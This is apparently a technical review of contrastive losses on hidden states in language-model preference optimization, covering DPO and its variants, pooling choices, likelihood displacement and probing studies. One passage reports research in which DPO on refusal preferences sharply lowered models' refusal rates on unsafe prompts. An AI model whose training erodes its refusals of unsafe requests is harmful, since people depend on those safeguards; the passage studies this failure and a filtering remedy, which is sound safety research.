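# Contrastive losses on hidden states in preference optimization

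## Preference pairs, hidden states and contrastive losses

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training that uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a judgment of which response is better. For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", one response might explain that air scatters blue light more than red, while another explains just as fluently that the sky reflects the ocean. An annotator marks the first as better. The usual training methods then raise the probability of the scattering answer relative to that of the ocean answer. With a representation loss, training would also adjust the vectors that the model computes internally while it processes each answer. The loss would pull the model's vectors toward those of the scattering answer and away from those of the ocean answer or, in some methods, keep them close to the vectors of an older copy of the model.

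The model in training is the policy, and the older copy, frozen before preference training starts, is the reference model. The scattering answer is the chosen response and the ocean answer the rejected one. A loss is a number that training tries to lower by adjusting the model's weights. An output-level loss depends only on the probabilities that models give to responses. A representation loss depends on the internal vectors, and training adds it with some weight $\lambda$:

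$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{representation}}$$

The hope is that a policy whose hidden states differ between good and bad answers will also rank new or reworded pairs as the annotators would. Only experiments can show whether it does, and readers need some technical background before they can judge them.

### From a comparison to a loss on probabilities

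Learning from comparisons requires a rule that connects a judgment to a number. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces through latent strengths: each item has a strength, and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$ gives

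$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

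The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. A separate reward model learns the scores $r$ from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then raises the policy's reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the best possible policy for the penalised objective has a known form:

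$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over every response the model could possibly write, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

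and the awkward term, the one with $Z(x)$, depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term drops out as soon as Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other. Put the policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for high probability on the annotators' actual choices, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which training averages over all pairs:

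$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In this loss, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for a whole response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a product over the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), with one factor for each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ makes the loss measure change since the start of training rather than how likely a response was to begin with. The scaled log-ratio $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It starts at zero, because the policy and reference model start out identical, and becomes positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference model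 does. The subtraction compares the two implicit rewards, $\sigma$ converts the difference into a predicted probability that the annotator picks $y_w$, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The push is strongest when the implicit reward of the rejected response is well above that of the chosen one, and it weakens as the chosen response's reward rises above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, a chosen response can lose probability during training as long as the rejected one loses more, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

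One variant recurs often enough to need its formula. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) drop the reference model and score a response by its average log-probability per token, with a target margin $\gamma$ between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

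Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Without that division, longer responses would tend to score lower simply for being long.

Several comparisons have found that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO and related methods. Lambert notes that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are much simpler to run than reinforcement learning.

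### From tokens to hidden states

The probabilities in these formulas come out at the very end of a computation, and a representation loss acts on what happens earlier. The standard architecture is the transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as a series of additions to a running vector. The model first looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector of $d$ numbers, the token's embedding. A stack of $L$ layers then updates the vector at every position. Inside each layer, an attention block brings in a weighted mixture of information from the current position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their output to what was already there. For the token at position $t$,

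$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. After the last layer comes the readout, for which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact formula:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_t^{(L)})\big)$$

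LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector. The matrix $W_U$ turns the result into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials.

A response of $T$ tokens therefore produces $L \times T$ hidden states, each with $d$ numbers. An output-level loss such as DPO depends on these states only through the log-probabilities of the $T$ response tokens. It changes the hidden states, because its gradient passes back through every layer, but it constrains them only as far as those probabilities require. A representation loss constrains the vectors directly.

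Attention in these models is causal, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden states over the prompt are therefore exactly the same whichever response follows. For example, the policy computes the same vectors for "Why is the sky blue?" whether the scattering answer or the ocean answer comes next, and the hidden states differ only at the response positions.

### One vector for a whole response

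Comparing two answers of different lengths calls for a single vector per answer, a response representation. The step that produces it is pooling.

The simplest choice is to keep only the last token's hidden state. Under causal attention, only that position has access to the whole text, which is why last-token pooling is the most common choice for causal models, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025). Reward models also use the last token. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a small linear layer takes the final-layer hidden state at the last real token, usually an end-of-sequence marker, and outputs the score $r$. Bradley-Terry training on hidden states is therefore routine, but it is done in a separate model used only for scoring, not in the policy that writes the answers.

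The model predicts the end-of-sequence token from the position before it, so the hidden state at that token does not affect the response's probability. If a representation loss on that state is used alongside DPO, it acts on a vector that DPO does not use, and the two losses interact only through the model's shared weights.

There is also evidence that the last token summarises long texts poorly. *Causal2Vec* (2025), which turns language models into text-embedding models, is motivated by findings that the end marker's vector depends heavily on the tokens near the end. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) bounds how much a change in one input token can affect the final vector. For last-token pooling, the bound depends on a single path of influence from that token to the last position, and this influence can shrink quickly as layers accumulate. In the paper's experiments, the quality of last-token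 vectors fell sharply as texts grew longer, while averaging held up better.

Averaging, or mean pooling, takes

$$z(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

over the response's tokens. Every token counts equally, so a signal present in only a few of them gets diluted. Two long answers that differ in a single wrong fact may end up with nearly the same average. Including the prompt in the sum brings them closer still, since those hidden states are identical for both. Max pooling goes the other way and keeps the largest value in each dimension, which preserves rare signals and is more sensitive to outliers. When *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the options for detecting environmental, social and governance themes in text, last-token pooling did best on the environmental task and max pooling on the other two. *PoolBench* (2026) evaluates 19 strategies,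 among them weighting tokens by the attention they receive and averaging only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

All of these comparisons concern text embeddings or concept detection. They suggest that the pooling choice also matters in preference training, but they cannot show which choice is right there.

Many contrastive methods add a learned projection. *Stochastic Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a large network (the backbone) produces a vector, a smaller network (the head) maps it to another vector, and the loss is applied to the head's output. For a language model, the head $g$ computes $v = g(z(y))$ and is trained alongside the policy. The projection allows training to select the directions in which similarity should count, without constraining the whole hidden state. However, the head can also learn some of what the loss was meant to teach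 the policy. The layer from which to take the hidden state is another choice.

### Pulling vectors together and pushing them apart

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. If both vectors have length 1, then $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so cosine similarity and squared distance each determine the other.

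Contrastive losses train a network to move a positive item toward an anchor and one or more negative items away from it. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains that without negatives, the network could satisfy the loss by mapping every input to the same vector, a failure called collapse.

The triplet loss is the plainest version. In *FaceNet*, a face-recognition system, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) took one photograph of a person as the anchor $a$, another photograph of the same person as the positive $p$, and somebody else's face as the negative $n$. With $f$ for the network's output vector, scaled to length 1, the loss is

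$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + m\big)$$

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by the margin $m$, and the triplet then contributes nothing to training. Most randomly drawn triplets already meet this condition, so Schroff and colleagues put much effort into finding hard ones. They also warn that the hardest negatives can cause collapse early in training, and recommend negatives that are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. In preference data, every pair comes with its own negative. The rejected response answers the same prompt and is often close to the chosen one in wording, which makes it a hard negative. The data do not supply an anchor, though, so each method has to pick one.

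InfoNCE replaces the margin with a classification problem. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained networks on speech, images and text to recognise the true continuation of a sequence among samples drawn from elsewhere. In the form now common, with cosine similarity as the score,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(a,p)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(\cos(a,p)/\tau\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\exp\big(\cos(a,n_k)/\tau\big)}$$

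The fraction is a softmax over $N$ candidates, and the loss is the standard classification loss for identifying the positive. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax responds to differences in similarity. *Causal2Vec* fixes it at 0.05, which multiplies every difference by 20. Unlike the triplet loss, InfoNCE never reaches zero, so even a well-separated triplet still contributes a small gradient.

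van den Oord and colleagues also connected the loss to mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The mutual information between anchor and positive is at least $\log N - \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}$, once one averages the loss over the data. A larger $N$ tightens the bound. With a single preference pair and no other negatives, $N$ is 2, and the bound can never certify more than $\log 2$, or one bit.

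### The contrast already inside DPO

With one positive and one negative, InfoNCE simplifies. Write $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the two scores, whatever they measure, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}} = -\log \sigma(s_+ - s_-)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again. It is a representation loss if the scores are cosine similarities divided by a temperature, and DPO if they are implicit rewards. The word "contrastive" can describe either one, which causes confusion in this literature.

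Three papers derive the connection between DPO and contrastive losses. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) starts with several responses to a prompt, each with a numerical rating. Its InfoNCA loss uses one softmax to turn the ratings into target probabilities and another to turn the policy's implicit rewards into predicted probabilities, then penalises the mismatch between them. With two responses, InfoNCA reduces to DPO as the temperature of the ratings softmax approaches zero, which puts all the target probability on the higher-rated response.

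*InfoPO*, by Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), derives the same result from the mutual information between a response and its label, "chosen" or "rejected", given the prompt. Estimating this quantity with InfoNCE, using the implicit reward as the score, reproduces the DPO loss term for term.

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a broader and looser account in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*. They imagine one model that writes the chosen responses and another that writes the rejected ones. Using a different bound on mutual information (Donsker-Varadhan), they interpret both RLHF and DPO as pulling the policy toward the first model and away from the second. The final step to DPO is not a strict substitution, because the score they select has the imagined chosen-response model in its denominator, while the DPO formula has the reference model there. Their account is still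 useful as an interpretation, but the derivations by Chen and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues better support the claim that DPO is an InfoNCE loss.

Each paper then uses its reading to propose a replacement for DPO, partly to stop the chosen response from losing probability. Chen and colleagues offer NCA, which constrains the level of each implicit reward and not just the gap. InfoPO swaps InfoNCE for another estimator and arrives at

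$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Lv and colleagues switch to an estimator based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which gave steadier gradients than their original bound in a synthetic test with a single negative.

Every quantity in these replacements is a probability that the policy or the reference model gives to a whole response. The replacements use no anchor vector and no distance between hidden states, so all three are output-level losses, even if their derivation is contrastive.

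## What a loss on output probabilities leaves open

DPO already changes the hidden states that a representation loss would adjust. A second loss requires extra computation and another weight to tune, so it is worth adding only if it determines something that neither DPO nor a simpler fix to DPO would.

### A difference without a level

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, not on their level. Suppose the policy starts with log-probabilities of −40 for the chosen answer (scattering) and −50 for the rejected one (ocean), and training moves them to −60 and −90. The chosen answer's implicit reward is now $20\beta$ higher than the rejected answer's, so the loss has fallen as intended, but the policy is about 500 million times less likely to write the chosen answer than it was before training.

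Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this flaw likelihood underdetermination. They explain that the level tends to fall because of forgetting. Earlier training stages make both responses far more probable than meaningless text, and further training tends to erode these high probabilities. DPO cannot restore them, because its updates shrink once the gap is wide, even if both responses have become improbable.

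Guo and colleagues trace the flaw to sampling. They take the DPO loss averaged over all pairs from some distribution of responses, and prove that it has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\sigma(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

The score $s(y)$ is the rate at which $y$ wins its comparisons, minus one half, so the first term raises or lowers the probability of each response separately. The second term needs no preference labels. It measures how far the policy's predicted preference between two responses is from 50%, and it is smallest when their implicit rewards are equal. If it covers every possible response, it vanishes only when the policy matches the reference model, so it constrains every probability. Ordinary DPO in effect computes this term from the labelled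 pairs alone, where it depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards in each pair and not on how high or low they both are.

Their method, PRO, restores the missing coverage with little computation. It treats all the unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. In their experiments, PRO reduced the underdetermination and performed about as well as DPO or better. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the divergence that penalises distance from the reference model. Both methods act on output probabilities. DPO's failure to determine the level of these probabilities is a real defect, but a term on the probabilities corrects it directly, while a loss on hidden states could only correct it indirectly.

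### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so when a chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which responses gain it. They call likelihood displacement benign when the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse responses.

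In their simplest test, a model states whether it agrees with a claim, using a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt. With "Yes" chosen over "No", the probability that Llama-3-8B gave to "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. This was fairly harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". With "No" chosen over "Never", OLMo-1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose notably, so training the model to prefer one way of disagreeing made it more likely to agree.

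DPO can raise the probability of tokens unrelated or opposite in meaning to the chosen one because of how the readout scores tokens. A token's score is the product of its row in the readout matrix $W_U$ with the hidden state $h$. Let $u_w$ and $u_l$ be the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens. The gap between their log-probabilities is $(u_w - u_l)\cdot h$, because the softmax's normaliser cancels, so DPO moves $h$ in the direction $u_w - u_l$. This raises the score of every token whose row points that way. If the rows for "No" and "Never" are alike, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder may favour tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

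A representation loss that pushes the two responses' hidden states apart would have nothing to separate in this case, because the model predicts both tokens from the same hidden state at the end of the prompt.

Longer responses do bring separate hidden states into play. For these, Razin and colleagues analyse DPO on one pair with very small training steps. They also make a simplification, treating each hidden state as a free parameter instead of the product of shared layers. Let $h_{w,k}$ be the final hidden state from which the policy predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h_{l,j}$ the same for the $j$-th token of the rejected one. According to their theorem, the chosen response's log-probability changes more negatively, apart from the effect of the readout rows, the larger this quantity is:

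$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\alpha^{-}_{kj}\;h_{w,k}\cdot h_{l,j}\;-\;\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha^{+}_{kk'}\;h_{w,k}\cdot h_{w,k'}$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the policy's next-token predictions. Inner products appear because all positions share one readout matrix. Lowering a rejected token's score changes that matrix in proportion to the hidden state at the token's position. If a hidden state in the chosen response points in a similar direction, the same change tends to lower the chosen token's score too. The second sum accounts for how raising one chosen token's score can also raise the scores of the others.

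In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, the coefficients were mostly positive. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = S_w\cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2 = S_w\cdot(S_l - S_w), \qquad S_w = \sum_k h_{w,k},\quad S_l = \sum_j h_{l,j}$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The score uses sums instead of averages, so it depends on response length. Hidden states from the same model tend to have positive inner products. For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, over 99% of the inner products measured were positive. Pairs with a short chosen response and a long rejected one therefore tend to score high.

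To test the prediction, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took subsets of 512 pairs around five percentiles of the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset separately. For every model, ranking the subsets by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much probability the chosen responses lost. In the low-scoring subsets, the chosen responses gained probability. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the losses, and neither did the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states. The second result counts against last-token pooling, because a contrastive loss on those vectors would act on a similarity that had no visible link to displacement.

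Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two answers to each from the model itself, and preferred refusals to non-refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

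Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering changes the data and the extra term acts on output probabilities, so neither remedy is a loss on hidden states.

The theorem suggests a loss on hidden states that pushes $S_l$ away from $S_w$. This would lower CHES and might slow displacement without discarding 95% of the data. That is still a conjecture, because the analysis lets each hidden state move independently, while a real loss moves them together through shared weights. Filtering may also have helped because it removed pairs whose labels give little information about whether to refuse, since high-scoring pairs were often two refusals or two non-refusals. A loss that separates their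 hidden states would keep these pairs and train harder on their labels. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) takes the middle position that such pairs may still contain useful local information even if a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it.

### Similar words, similar meanings, shared preferences

Annotators judge an answer's meaning, but DPO trains on the particular tokens that express it. "The sky reflects the ocean" and "The ocean reflects the sky" contain the same words, but only the second is true. "Air scatters blue light most" and "Short wavelengths bounce off gas molecules more than long ones" share almost no words but make nearly the same point. If hidden states track meaning better than tokens do, a loss on them might extend a preference to rewordings. This argument also motivates GANPO, which holds the policy's representations close to a reference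 model's.

However, some transfer to paraphrases happens even without a second loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that DPO also raised the likelihoods of semantically similar responses outside the training pairs. The paper calls this semantic spillover and offers it as a possible cause of displacement, because updates from many pairs can interfere with one another even if each works as intended on its own.

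A bigger difficulty is that texts that standard embeddings treat as similar in meaning may still deserve opposite judgments. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this on 11 datasets from online deliberation platforms, where people write opinions and rate other people's statements. Each triplet had a participant's own text as the anchor, a statement the participant rated higher as the positive, and one the participant rated lower as the negative. Four widely used text encoders placed the positive closer to the anchor, by cosine similarity, in 58% to 65% of natural triplets.

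They then had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts into 875 hard triplets. The negative in these keeps the anchor's vocabulary and reverses its stance, while the positive keeps the stance and changes the vocabulary. One anchor wants something to be legal because religion has no place in politics. Its negative turns "legal" into "illegal" and "no place" into "a place", and its positive makes the case for secular law in new words. The encoder sentence-T5-XL put the negative at a similarity of 0.87 to the anchor and the positive at only 0.82. Over all the triplets, the shares in the correct order were:

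| Encoder | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Guessing would get half of them right. BGE-large's 6.3% means that it almost always placed the opposite opinion closer than the shared one.

Blair and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the difference in cosine similarity into two parts:

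$$\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n) = \Delta_{\text{preference}} + \Delta_{\text{nuisance}}$$

Cosine similarity gives equal weight to the preference part, which comes from the few directions in the embedding space that encode a person's stance on the topic, and the nuisance part, which comes from everything else, including style and wording. In natural data, people who agree often write alike, so the nuisance part helps to produce the right answer. In hard triplets, the nuisance part favors the wrong answer and outweighs the preference part.

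Rejected responses are often hard negatives, so a representation loss built on plain cosine similarity would probably meet the difficult case often. The numbers come from text encoders and political opinions, so they don't transfer to a policy's hidden states. The same work shows that the embeddings did contain the information needed to rank the responses correctly. In the legality example, a projection learned from votes on the topic gave the positive a similarity of 0.99 and the negative −0.74. Fine-tuning the encoder on synthetic hard triplets also corrected the order, but only narrowly, with 0.81 for the positive and 0.79 for the negative. The researchers also prove that on triplets where the nuisance part favours the negative on average, giving the nuisance part less weight always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. A contrastive loss in a policy would likewise need labels that teach it which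 directions to ignore.

### How much preference hidden states already encode

If a model's hidden states already separate good answers from bad ones before preference training, a representation loss could strengthen that separation. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that takes a frozen model's hidden states as input.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, probed Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, then trained probes on 32,000 pairs of assistant replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices, and tested them on 8,000 other pairs. A linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of the test pairs, and a small nonlinear network did so in 64.9%. Picking the longer reply was right in 51.8%, so length alone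 does not explain the probes' accuracy.

The paper's first version reported much higher figures, 95.2% for a nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe, but Kirin has withdrawn both. The evaluator's test had always shown the preferred reply first, and the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. The linear probe's test examples came from pairs it had trained on. Both mistakes are easy to make in any pairwise evaluation, including evaluations of a policy trained with a representation loss.

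The labels limit how accurate the probes could be, so 65% is less weak than it sounds. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) estimates that 30% to 40% of pairs in human-labelled preference data are incorrect or ambiguous. Averaging over hundreds of tokens, some of which both conversations share, will also have weakened the signal. The probes show that some preference information is present, but not how much.

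It is also unclear whether the model stores a comparison between two replies or a value for each. A linear probe on the difference between two vectors can't distinguish these, because it computes $w\cdot(z_w - z_l) = w\cdot z_w - w\cdot z_l$, which is the same as scoring each reply alone and subtracting. Kirin therefore trained a second nonlinear network that reads both replies together. It outperformed the network that scores them separately by 0.7 points, but the 95% interval of 0.0 to 1.4 is too wide to settle the question. A contrastive loss that compares the representations of two replies has no clear advantage here over a learned score for each reply.

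Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared hidden states across prompt-response samples and found that two samples with the same preference label had more similar states, on average, than two with different labels. The gap grew from layer to layer. A reward model also gave closer scores to samples with more similar deep-layer states.

Averages can differ even when individual pairs overlap heavily, as in Kirin's probes. A reward model also needs some training before the raw states are useful to it. Huang and colleagues fed the policy's hidden states into a separate reward model and used its scores for reinforcement learning. With an untrained connection between the two, the resulting Llama-3-8B policy had a length-controlled win rate of 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, and training the connection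 gave 34.5%. This training changes how the reward model uses the hidden states but puts no loss on the states themselves.

Probes and similarities show only correlations. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an intervention that switched off one attention layer of Llama-3-8B at a time and measured how the score margin between a target answer and an alternative changed. The questions came from ConFiQA, where a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training and the target answer follows the passage. In 283 of 300 cases, at least one layer supported the target answer, raising the margin by more than 0.5, while another counteracted that support, lowering the margin by more than 0.5.

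DPO changed this pattern but did not eliminate it. The layers' average effects shifted by 1.00 margin units, and 8 of the 32 changed sign, but 11 layers still had an average effect against the target. This is some of the best evidence that a policy can prefer the right answer while parts of its computation push towards the wrong one. It does not establish that these remaining effects are harmful, or that a contrastive loss would remove them.

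Another method in the same paper edits hidden states without a representation loss. It freezes the model and learns small changes to the hidden states at a few selected places, using at most 16,384 parameters. The training loss has the form of DPO and depends only on response scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, the edits raised GPT-J-6B's win rate against human-written references from 44.4% to 61.7%, close to the 62.1% of a DPO-trained version. Adding edits to the DPO version raised its win rate to 68.6%. Results on ConFiQA were less consistent, and one setting that produced the target answer in 82% of cases never produced it in the exact form required. The gain on top of DPO suggests that DPO left room to improve the hidden states, though an output-level signal was enough to improve them.

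### How far DPO changes representations by itself

Whether a second loss is needed also depends on how much DPO alone changes the hidden states. On a first reading, *REAL* suggests that it changes them very little. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues averaged the last layer's hidden states over each response and tracked the averages across six checkpoints of DPO training. The averages changed only slightly, and the distribution of similarities between paired responses stayed the same.

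That stability holds only when the model reads responses without their prompts. When the researchers fed in the prompt and response together, the vectors clearly changed. A representation loss would normally use the states from prompt and response together, because a policy writes its response after a prompt, so the stable vectors are less relevant to such a loss. *REAL* used them to choose which response pairs to send to annotators before training starts, and it adds no loss on hidden states. Its experiments favoured dissimilar pairs, as the CHES filter did, partly because annotators make fewer mistakes on them.

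In *SemPA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that DPO can improve representations considerably when the preferences concern meaning. They used triplets made for testing logical inference, each with a premise, a sentence that follows from it and a sentence that contradicts it. They prompted the model to reword the premise while keeping its meaning, with the sentence that follows as the chosen response and the contradiction as the rejected one. After ordinary DPO on 40,000 to 80,000 such triplets, they took the last token's hidden state as a sentence embedding and compared the similarities between embeddings with human ratings. The average correlation, times 100, rose from 70.03 to 77.69 for LLaMA2-7B and from 71.90 to 78.10 for LLaMA3-8B.

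That training applied no loss term to hidden states. The LLaMA2 result still beat the 75.92 of LLM2Vec, which applies a contrastive loss to vectors, though LLM2Vec also changes the model's attention pattern, so the loss is not the only difference. *SemPA* is therefore evidence against the claim that only a representation loss can organise hidden states by meaning. Choosing pairs that differ in meaning may have much of the same effect. The paper did not test whether better sentence embeddings also make a policy's preferences more consistent, and the hard triplets are a reason to doubt it.

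DPO does worse with ordinary preference data. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on three models after six kinds of preference training. On Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, DPO made chosen and rejected responses harder to separate linearly than in the starting model. SimPO, which also works on output probabilities, did not improve the separation either. The paper suggests that DPO interferes with structure that instruction tuning had already built. Of all these findings, this is the strongest argument for a loss on hidden states, since a loss on output probabilities can fall while the hidden states become less linearly separable. It does not show that the reduced separability matters, because the policy can still rank the responses correctly through directions that the probe uses poorly.

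The effect of training on hidden states can also vary with depth. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared the hidden states of models trained by different methods on mathematics problems. It used CKA, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry. Similarity stayed above 0.99 throughout for two methods based on imitation. In the comparison involving DPO, it fell in the final third of the layers, to about 0.45 for Qwen3-4B and 0.62 for Llama-3.2-3B.

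*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes in the later layers after ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as translation and question answering, so the late change isn't specific to preference training. It doesn't mean that DPO trains only those layers, either. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so small changes across layers can accumulate into a large one near the end. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), standard DPO spread its weight updates more evenly over depth than the paper's own method did.

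Other studies found the important change elsewhere. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) traced most of the preference effect to layer 8 in a model with layers 0 to 15, but it used a single pair of models and a small subset of the data. *GRAFT* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after preference training and found the change concentrated at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29 to 30, depending on the architecture. The probes in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* separated preferences best in the middle of the network, before or after the halfway point. A representation loss at the last layer would then act where DPO already changes the hidden states a great deal, but possibly not where the preference is easiest to detect.

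## How a representation loss is built and how it can go wrong

The layer is only one of several choices behind a representation loss. With the others written out, the objective for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}(a,p,n), \qquad v(y) = g_\phi\Big(\text{pool}_t\; h_t^{(\ell)}(x,y)\Big)$$

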